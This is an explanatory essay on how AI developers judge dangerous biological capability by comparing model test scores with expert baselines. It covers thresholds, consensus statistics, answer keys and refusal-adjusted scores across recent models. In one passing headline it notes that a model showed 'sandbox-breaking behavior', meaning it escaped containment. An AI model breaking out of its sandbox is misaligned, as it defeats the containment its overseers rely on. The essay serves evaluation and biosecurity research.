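# Expert Baselines in AI Capability Evaluation: Why Beating the Average Expert Does Not Settle Whether a Model Is Dangerous

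## What dangerous-capability tests are meant to decide

A dangerous-capability test is an exam or exercise that an AI developer gives a model, usually before release, to find out whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. Most of the published work concerns biological weapons; other tests cover chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers run these tests because, under their own safety policies, the safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do. A model that could do little harm may be released with ordinary safeguards, but one that could help a would-be attacker needs stronger ones, such as filters that block certain requests, checks on who gets access, and tighter security against theft. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from comparing the model's score with human experts' scores on the same questions.

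Developers can do harm by restricting a model too much or too little. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers one underlying model in two versions. The widely available version, Fable 5.2, has filters that block most biology research tasks (an older model, Opus 5, answers instead), and organisations that want the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for such work must apply through a verification programme. If a developer sets the threshold for stronger safeguards too low, honest biologists lose a useful tool, but if it sets the threshold too high, the few people the filters are meant to stop can use that tool too.

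### From threat scenario to safeguard

The developer starts with a threat scenario, an account of who might do what with the model's help. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree and some money and time wants to produce a known pathogen, but keeps failing because nobody experienced is around to explain what went wrong. From this scenario the developer derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. In this example, the threshold is the ability to give such a person significant help. Testing that ability by having someone make the weapon would be unsafe, so the developer looks for a proxy test, a harmless task that draws on the same skill, such as working out why an ordinary laboratory procedure failed. The developer compares the model's score with some reference point, considers any other evidence it has, and decides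 whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, or if the developer cannot rule that out, the developer applies the stronger safeguards.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give a stricter version of this chain, which they take from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. A developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a test score, and another for how well its safeguards work, and sets a threshold for each. If the risk proxy reaches its threshold, the safeguard proxy must reach its threshold too. The developer must use risk modelling to show why safeguards of that strength would keep the remaining risk below the tolerated level. If it can't achieve the required safeguards, it pauses development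 or deployment.

Actual policies are looser than that. Stelling and Murray's group, at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The grades cover only the written policies, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its grade. Still, an outsider who reads "significant help" in a policy can't tell which test score would count as significant.

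Developers care about risk but use ability as the trigger, a choice that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, presents as a compromise in its issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. A threshold based on risk itself would be the most direct, but nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack with much confidence. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Ability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power, though it leaves out much of what an attack needs. The Forum concedes that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles, such as access to a laboratory and to dangerous materials, and it recommends treating the threshold mainly as a prompt for further assessment or safeguards.

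### Novice-level and expert-level thresholds

The policies largely agree on one threshold for biology, which concerns uplift to people with limited scientific training. Uplift means how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they have. Several developers add a higher threshold for a model that could help trained specialists create new and more dangerous biological threats. The names of the thresholds differ between companies, and Anthropic's have changed.

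| | Novice-level threshold | Expert-level threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Critical |
| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 |

OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum reproduced as of May 2025, a model is High if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Only help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021 counts. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

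Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 its novice-level threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year, and compared what they could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, was the ability to substantially uplift weapons development in moderately resourced state programmes.

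The baseline years are fixed, at 2021 and 2023, so that measured uplift reflects cumulative gains in ability. If a developer instead compared each new model with whatever was freely available that month, including other recent models, the measured uplift might stay small indefinitely while absolute ability kept rising. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, and the Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

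Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The two thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, hence CB-1 and CB-2. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the lower one as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The older wording had "or" where this one has "and". On a literal reading a model could once reach the threshold by helping with a single stage, and now has to help with the whole course from acquisition to use. (Whether Anthropic's evaluators apply it that literally is another matter.)

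The expert-level threshold has moved further. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, it applied to models that could significantly help threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with possible damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May Anthropic revised it to match the threat it had in mind more closely. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, links the revision to the name CB-2 in its record of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. A model now reaches the threshold if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. With the model, this team could complete work for which it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists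 if it had only the best AI models of 2023. The revision also lowered the level of possible damage to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

This wording strongly affects which human baseline is appropriate. In this scenario, the attacker already employs someone with the skills of an average PhD biologist. A model that matches those skills adds little to such a team, although it might add a great deal to the lone graduate in the novice-level scenario. So a finding that a model performs like a typical expert could be alarming for the novice-level threshold but nearly irrelevant for this one.

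The safeguards also differ by threshold. For the lower one, Anthropic commits to ASL-3 protections: automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users, continual attempts to break the filters, rewards for outsiders who succeed, and security controls. ASL stands for AI Safety Level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first edition of the policy used this name for the safeguards it required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic undertook to pause if it could not put them in place in time. For the higher threshold, Anthropic now plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including enough security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with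 a stolen model, but does not promise to meet that recommendation on its own.

### What a proxy test can stand in for

Proxy tests let developers assess a model without rehearsing an attack, and they make the question narrow enough to grade. The Frontier Model Forum's approach is to look for bottlenecks, the stages where attempts to create a biological threat tend to stall, and to check whether a model helps with each one much better than other resources do. Troubleshooting is often tested because it takes the same skill whether or not the experiment is benign.

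One example is TroubleshootingBench, a test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published alongside the model. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially so that a model could not simply recall the text. They then wrote three questions for each of the 52 procedures. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to find the cause. Twelve other PhD experts took the test. OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold, meaning that reaching it is evidence of the dangerous ability but not proof.

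The test is meant to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and rarely write down. If novices are held back by a lack of this knowledge, a model that has it is more worrying than one that knows only the textbooks. An evaluator can check whether the model's short written answer names the right fault, but this doesn't show whether a beginner with the apparatus in front of them could act on the advice.

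A low score can mislead too, because it depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5's main reasoning model for OpenAI with its safeguards in place, the model refused every prompt in the longer and more hands-on tasks. SecureBio needed a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual refusals, to measure the model's ability on those tasks. Testers can also underestimate a model that does answer. In a review of its own practice in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

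### Why the comparison is with people

A model's percentage score means very little without a human score to compare it with. On a virology troubleshooting test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, the median specialist scored 22.1%. A model that scored 40% would be well ahead of that specialist, but a reader who didn't know the human result could easily find the score reassuring, because 40% would be a failing grade in most university courses.

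The other reason is that developers word the thresholds in terms of people, such as what a novice could do with help or which specialist a team could do without. Human expertise is the thing in short supply, so it is natural to check whether the model has it. If the model's advice is as good as an expert's, perhaps it can serve as the mentor that the novice in the threat scenario lacks.

The threshold concerns what people achieve with the model, but the expert comparison measures what the model achieves by itself on an exam, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether the model crosses the threshold. An uplift study is more direct. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the ordinary resources, then compare how the two groups do. The expert comparison needs only a set of questions and a dozen or so willing scientists, which partly explains why developers use it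 so often. Its result also depends on how the expert baseline is set, because a typical expert, one of the best, and a group's consensus answer can score very differently.

### The puzzle of 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. On a set of tacit-knowledge questions that OpenAI had built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, every model in the comparison beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert, who scored 63%, but none reached the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers. These results could be cited for or against calling the model expert-level, but neither comparison measures what a novice could do with the model's help.

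Anthropic had run into the same difficulty a few months earlier with Claude Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed release if either the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or Anthropic had put ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the novice-level threshold for every earlier model, but Opus 4 was too capable for that, so the company applied ASL-3. It then had to assess whether the model needed ASL-4, the next tier. Anthropic could score the model on biology tasks and compare it with people, but it found it hard to say which result would be high enough to warrant ASL-4. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still admits that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has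 passed a threshold.

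## The average expert, the top expert and the expert consensus

OpenAI used experts' answers to its tacit-knowledge questions to calculate two human baselines, 63% for the 80th-percentile PhD and 80% for the consensus. A claim that a model is "expert-level" therefore means little unless the developer says which baseline it used.

### Six baselines from one group of experts

Suppose ten biologists take a 100-question test and score 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60 and 85. An evaluator who wants to compare a model's score with a human baseline has at least six baselines to choose from.

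| Baseline | How the evaluator gets it | What it estimates | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean expert | Adds up the scores and divides by the number of experts | How well an expert picked at random does, on average | 42 |
| Median expert | Ranks the experts and takes the middle score | The score a model must beat to outdo half the group | 37.5 |
| 80th-percentile expert | Finds the score that four in five experts do not exceed | How well a strong but not exceptional expert does | 50 |
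| Best expert | Takes the highest score | What the ablest person in the group can do alone | 85 |
| Consensus baseline | Takes the experts' most common answer to each question and grades those answers as one exam paper | What the experts know between them when nobody confers | Depends on who got which questions right |
| Deliberating team | Lets the experts talk and grades the answers they agree on | What the same people can do when they work together | Needs a separate test |

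A model that scores 40 on this test is above the median expert score but below the mean, so whether it has "beaten the average expert" depends on which average the developer meant. The mean is higher because one expert scored 85, which raised the mean without changing the median.

The 80th percentile and the best score are unstable when the group is small. With twelve experts, as on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so replacing a couple of the experts could move it by several points. The best score also depends on luck and on how many people take the test. If twelve equally able experts each have an even chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, the top score will average about 61%.

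All of these numbers depend on whom the evaluator recruits, and credentials indicate ability only roughly. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed how users of an online platform diagnosed teaching cases. Medical students got 55.8% right, residents and fellows (doctors still in training) got 65.5%, and fully trained attending physicians got 63.9%. The difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. An evaluator who recruited residents instead of students would have raised the baseline by almost ten points, but using attending physicians instead of residents would have changed it little.

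The consensus score doesn't belong to any one expert, because the evaluator assembles it from answers the experts gave while working alone. A team that deliberates can find answers that a vote would miss because no member could find them alone. For example, one member may notice that a reagent was old while another knows how an old reagent affects the result. But Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, warn that discussion is prone to groupthink, where people settle on a view because the others seem to hold it. The consensus baseline could therefore be higher or lower than what the same experts would achieve as a team, and an evaluator who has measured one shouldn't report it as the other.

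### Why a panel beats its members

If three experts answer the same three questions and each gets a different one wrong, each scores 67%. Two of the three are right on every question, so the consensus scores 100%. The best-known early demonstration of this effect used estimates instead of votes. According to Wolf and colleagues, Francis Galton found that pooling a large number of individual guesses gave the weight of an ox almost perfectly.

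The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the conditions for this in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as guilty or innocent, made by majority vote. Its two premises are that the voters are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. If both hold and every voter is equally competent, the group's chance of being right rises with its size and approaches certainty.

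Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 3 × (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three experts are each right 60% of the time, make independent errors and decide by majority vote, the panel is right about 65% of the time. A panel of 11 such experts is right about 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98%.

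Adding two experts to a panel can change its result only if the existing majority leads by one vote. In that situation the other votes cancel out, and the deciding vote is wrong with probability 0.4. Two newcomers who are both right (0.36) would then correct the result, so the probability of a correction is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. The deciding vote is right with probability 0.6, and two newcomers who are both wrong (0.16) would overturn it, so the probability of a new error is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. Corrections are more likely than new errors, so the panel improves. If each expert were right only 40% of the time, extra members would make the panel worse, and a panel of 11 would be right only about 25% of the time.

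Mammography is a good test of this because researchers can find out later which women had cancer. Wolf and colleagues had 101 radiologists' independent readings of 182 mammograms, about 92 readings per mammogram. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined their readings using several rules, including a simple majority. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer for further tests and 34% of the women without it. Larger groups did better on both measures, though groups of nine achieved most of the improvement. The groups also outperformed the best radiologist among their members.

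A panel doesn't always beat its best member. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, found that groups beat the average reader, but beat their best reader only when the readers were of similar ability. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority vote of the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the first expert alone. For this reason, *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of group decisions, often favours weighting each member's vote by reliability. One of the rules in the mammography study gave a reader with accuracy p a weight of log(p/(1−p)), so a 90% expert would count for more than five 60% experts. The consensus baseline gives everyone one vote, so it can understate the accuracy an evaluator could get from the same answers.

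### When the experts share a mistake

Independence is the harder premise to meet. Suppose all the experts give the same wrong answers to 20% of the questions, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. A panel of them will also get those questions wrong, so it cannot score above 80%, however large it is.

An evaluator may not be able to detect this from the experts' scores. If each expert is still right 60% of the time overall, each must be right on three-quarters of the remaining questions. A panel of 11 then scores about 77%, slightly more than the 75% it would score if the experts were fully independent. A panel of 101 scores 80%, compared with 98% if the experts were independent. An evaluator who tested 11 experts would see an ordinary gain from pooling, with no sign that adding more experts could raise the score by only about three more percentage points.

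Pooling can even lower the score. Suppose half the questions are easy, and 90% of experts get each one right, while the other half are misleading, and only 30% do. The average expert scores 60%. A majority vote of 11 independent experts gets almost all of the easy questions right but only about 8% of the misleading ones, for a total of 54%. Condorcet's theorem requires experts to be more likely right than wrong on each question, and an average score above 50% doesn't guarantee that.

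Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence undermines independence in every courtroom and in many expert panels. The facts affect members' votes only through the one body of evidence they all see. If that evidence points the wrong way, it misleads everyone, and extra members bring no new information about the case. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, go further and see a basic tension between independence and competence. For example, once we know that a question is one of the misleading ones described above, the experts' votes are independent, because one expert's error tells us nothing more about another's. But each expert is then more likely to be wrong than right.

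Shared errors occur in practice. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, from May 2026, tested dermatologists on skin images that had been difficult for neural networks and on images that all the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists did poorly on the difficult images too. Faulty labels probably don't explain this, because tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 difficult-image labels that the researchers could trace. Something in the images seems to have misled both the dermatologists and the networks.

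Members who make different mistakes are more valuable to a panel than members who merely score well. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, more than 2,000 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed. Four of the five models beat the average physician. But each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in between 34% and 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time. These are old models, and newer ones would surely miss less. Still, the study shows that models can beat the average expert while lacking much of what a few ordinary experts know between them.

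When the models were wrong, their answers were also more likely to match each other than to match the physicians' answers. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a person, even if the model has the higher score.

### Four choices, or none

On the many tests that offer more than two possible answers, the most common answer can win without a majority. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* used this rule for groups of three to eight people, taking the disease category with the most votes as the group's diagnosis and breaking ties at random.

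With four choices, pooling experts' votes can work even if each expert is right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. If each expert picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of the three wrong answers 20% of the time, a group of three is right about 45% of the time and a group of 11 about 63%, because the errors are spread over three options. But if 30% of experts choose the right answer and 40% choose the same tempting wrong one, a large enough group will almost always be wrong.

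Written answers can't be put to a vote until somebody decides which ones count as the same, and this decision affects the result. In Barnett and colleagues' study, users typed in ranked lists of diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to a user's first choice, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on, then added up the points across the group. They marked a list as correct if its top three included the right diagnosis. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Pairs of doctors from other specialties, with their answers pooled this way, were right in 77.7% of cases, against 66.3% for single specialists working in their own field.

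The marking rule changed these figures considerably. Counting only the group's first choice lowered the accuracy of groups of nine to 70.3%, while counting the top five raised it to 89.6%. A developer could therefore get a baseline that was hard or easy to beat from the same people and cases, depending on which figure it reported as "the consensus".

Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, found a subtler problem in this procedure. Barnett's team had merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for the wrong ones, so votes for a wrong answer could be split among its different names. Kurvers's group instead wrote software that matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" counted as one answer and "sleep apnea" as another. With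 this method, on 1,333 of the original cases, single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and groups of ten 76%. Pooling still helped, but the individual baseline was about 16 points lower than in Barnett's study on largely the same cases, presumably in large part because exact matching is stricter than a sympathetic human marker.

Laboratory troubleshooting has no obvious counterpart to that vocabulary. Two biologists may blame a failed experiment on the same fault in different words, or describe two different faults in similar words. An evaluator could break the answers into separate claims and take a vote on each, but the majority views may be inconsistent. Suppose one expert thinks that the sample was contaminated and that contamination would explain the result. A second agrees that it was contaminated but denies that this would explain the result, and a third thinks contamination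 would explain the result but sees no sign of it. A majority accepts each claim, yet two of the three experts reject the diagnosis that follows from them. The evaluator could avoid this by asking the experts to agree on a single written answer, but the baseline would then measure the performance of a team that had deliberated.

### Consensus as the answer key

Expert consensus also serves as the answer key in these tests, which means that experts' agreement decides which answers count as correct. This differs from the consensus baseline, where the evaluator grades the experts' most common answers against a key and compares their score with the model's. If the same experts filled both roles on the same questions, their consensus would score 100% by definition. OpenAI's experts scored 80% by consensus, so their most common answer differed from the key on about one question in five. The score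 doesn't show whether the experts or the key was right on those questions.

LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks that OpenAI published in June 2026, uses agreement in the second way. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that 173 scientists with PhDs and industry experience wrote the tasks, each with its own marking scheme (25 criteria on average). Every task then went through at least two rounds of expert review. The reviewers had to tie each task to a verifiable answer or to a consensus of at least 90% of experts in the field. With fewer than ten reviewers, 90% requires all of them to agree.

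Such a high bar makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it is also likely to exclude questions on which good scientists disagree, unless someone can verify the answer. Some of those may be the questions where a rare specialist's judgement matters most. Recognising a good answer is also easier than producing one, so nine in ten reviewers could endorse a marking scheme that few of them would have satisfied working alone. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives no score for human scientists, so for now the test compares models with one another and with the answers experts accept, but not with experts' own performance.

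HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, makes it possible to measure how far experts agree when they apply marking criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for marking answers in HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether particular answers met 34 "consensus criteria" that recur across many conversations.

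Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 of those verdicts and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Nearly all the cases had exactly two graders, so if one physician's verdicts were used as the answer key, the other would score roughly 77%, even if both were competent. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not arise mainly because some physicians graded more strictly than others.

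Some of the disagreement came from how the questions were written. Physicians split in 28% of cases where the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, against 13% where nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written questions would therefore reduce disagreement, though the researchers estimate that this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. They also point out that a single "correct" label does not distinguish a wrong answer from one that sides with a minority of physicians. When there are only two graders and they disagree, there is no way to tell which one holds the minority view.

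The same problem affects how we should read low human scores. The typical specialist scored about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the key to each question as "a few virologists' consensus" and concludes that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. An expert may miss a question because she doesn't know the answer or because she has good reasons to tackle the problem another way, and her mark is the same in both cases. One way to tell these cases apart would be to show experts the key and its reasoning afterwards and count how many change their minds.

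If experts disagreed as much on the virologists' questions as physicians did in HealthBench, a fully informed expert would still score about 77%, far above the virologists' 22%. This suggests that most of the missing marks reflect things the virologists didn't know. The comparison is only rough, though, because HealthBench's physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on someone else's answer, and experts can diverge in many more ways when choosing or composing an answer to a practical problem.

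A consensus key also distorts a model's score, because the model loses marks for being right where the key is wrong and gains them for making the same mistake. SecureBio suspects that models do well on its test because their training text contains so much expert consensus. If so, a model's answers would resemble a poll of the field and repeat its shared errors, some of which the key would count as correct. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Someone would have to run the experiments to settle these cases, just as cancer records settled which mammogram readings were right.

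### Two models with the same score

All the baselines so far reduce an expert or a model to a single number, which can hide how performance varies by area. Suppose a test has five areas of 20 questions each. One model is reliable in two areas and nearly useless in the other three, while another is mediocre everywhere. Five human specialists, one from each area, also take the test. Each gets 16 questions right in their own area and six in each of the others.

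| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Area 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 18 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| Broad model | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Specialist in area 1 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 40 |

All five specialists score 40 in total, so the mean, median, 80th percentile and top scores are all 40, and both models beat every specialist. If the evaluator instead compares each specialist with the models only on the specialist's own area, the narrow model beats two of the five and the broad model beats none. SecureBio made this kind of comparison when it gave each virologist questions tailored to their declared expertise and scored the models on the same questions.

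In this example, the consensus baseline also differs from a deliberating team. Five specialists who discuss the questions and defer to whoever knows the area could get 80% of them right. A simple vote could do much worse, because on every question the one specialist who knows the area gets a single vote, as does each of the four who mostly don't.

Which model is more capable depends on the job. Someone who lacks knowledge only in area 1 would get the right answer from the narrow model 90% of the time and from the broad one 45% of the time. But if a project needs one right answer in each of the five areas, and success in one area doesn't affect success in another, the broad model succeeds 1.8% of the time, the narrow one 0.3%, and a lone specialist 0.6%. A team of specialists, each handling their own area, succeeds about 33% of the time, although no member scored more than 40 on the test.

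Real score profiles are also uneven, though less extreme. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, passed 36.1% of the LifeSciBench tasks. OpenAI reports pass rates of 57.7% on tasks about bringing laboratory findings into medical use and 30.3% on data analysis. The model passed 45.1% of text-only tasks, compared with 28.1% of those that came with files or web links.

Partial credit can hide a similar difference within a single area. A model must earn 70% of the points on a LifeSciBench task to pass it. GPT-Rosalind averaged 57.6% across all tasks, and on 109 of them it rarely passed but earned at least half the points. A model that earned exactly 60% on every task would have a higher average but pass none.

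## How AI models have scored against measured expert baselines

OpenAI gives each new flagship model the same four biology tests to help decide whether it has reached the novice-level threshold. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company thinks a novice's main obstacle is probably learning to work in a laboratory, especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it tests models on those skills. Each test has an indicative threshold based on human experts' scores.

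| Test | Questions | Experts | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322, each asking for every true statement in a list | 36 virologists | 31% (roughly the 80th percentile) |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | 19 PhD scientists | 54% (80th percentile) |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | 60, four choices each | Number not given | 80% (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

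GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passed three of the four, but it passed the Gryphon set only after OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, but it acknowledges that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

### What the tests ask

Virologists with PhDs or working towards them wrote and reviewed SecureBio's virology questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The test-taker gets credit only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. A random guesser would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

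This marking rule magnifies differences in ability. If a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, she gets the whole question right 0.8⁷ = 21% of the time. That is close to the 22.1% that the 36 virologists averaged. Someone who judges each statement correctly 92% of the time gets the question right 56% of the time, which is about Astra's score. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a model can score two and a half times as high as the experts when its accuracy on each statement is only 12 percentage points higher.

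ProtocolQA Open-Ended is based on a multiple-choice test from FutureHouse, a research organisation. FutureHouse took common published procedures, introduced egregious errors, and described what happened when someone followed the altered versions. The test-taker has to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to short answers, which are harder and closer to real use. The 19 scientists who set the baseline all had PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

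The Gryphon questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat, focusing on points where inexperience would hold someone back. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific intended some of them to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that finding the answer would require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing the right people. Others have answers known only to those who have tried the procedure. The questions are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. Blind guessing would yield 15 correct answers out of 60, and the experts' consensus was right on 48.

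TroubleshootingBench also uses unpublished procedures, and its errors are subtler than those in ProtocolQA. The two tests otherwise look similar, yet models have consistently passed TroubleshootingBench and failed ProtocolQA. If memorising published procedures helped much, we would expect the opposite.

Most of the difference comes from the human scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, scored 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench and 43.5% on ProtocolQA, a difference of less than five points. The experts' 80th-percentile scores were 36.4% and 54%, a difference of almost 18 points in the other direction. Experienced scientists probably find it easier to spot a blatant mistake in a familiar procedure than a subtle one in a stranger's private procedure. Different people set the two baselines, which may also explain some of the difference. A model can therefore score below the expert baseline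 on one test and above it on another because the experts found the second test harder, even if its own score changes little.

### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's comparison for GPT-5 reached the experts' consensus on the Gryphon set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and two earlier models also fell short when refusals earned no credit. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with more parallel computation, narrowly passed with 81.67%. All the models in that comparison beat the average virologist but failed ProtocolQA.

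GPT-5.6 followed in June in three versions. Sol was the most capable overall, while Terra and Luna were smaller and faster. The table gives the family's best score beside Astra's. The refusal-adjusted column counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6, best version | Astra, raw | Astra, refusal-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.5% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
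| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | 80% | 84.1% (refusal-adjusted) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On three of the tests, Astra's raw score is within about two points of GPT-5.6's. Its adjusted scores are much higher on some tests, but OpenAI attributes the increases mostly to safety training. Astra refused more questions than earlier models, and every refusal adds to the adjusted score. Anyone comparing Astra's adjusted score with an older model's raw score would conclude, probably wrongly, that biology ability had improved sharply.

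OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's decision to treat both new models as High in biology and chemistry, and says results on the High-level biology tests "regressed slightly". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), based on independent testing, also reports mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. So scores on the four tests stayed close to flat during a year of rapid progress in AI, at a level above most of the experts.

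SecureBio also compares models with the best individual on its panels. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of its four knowledge tests, as previous OpenAI models had. On these tests, the models now beat the expert baseline whether it is set at the average expert, the 80th percentile or the best expert.

A percentile claim, such as that a model beats 94% of virologists, measures how many people the model outscored, not how many questions it answered correctly. SecureBio compared the models with each of 36 virologists on that virologist's own set of questions, and outscoring 34 of them gives 94%. A model can do this while getting most of the questions wrong. The sample is also small. If the virologists were a random sample of their profession, outscoring 34 of 36 would be compatible with the model beating anywhere from about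 81% to 99% of the profession.

### How to count a refusal

A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. OpenAI uses automated probes to identify refusals, and counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had answered every question.

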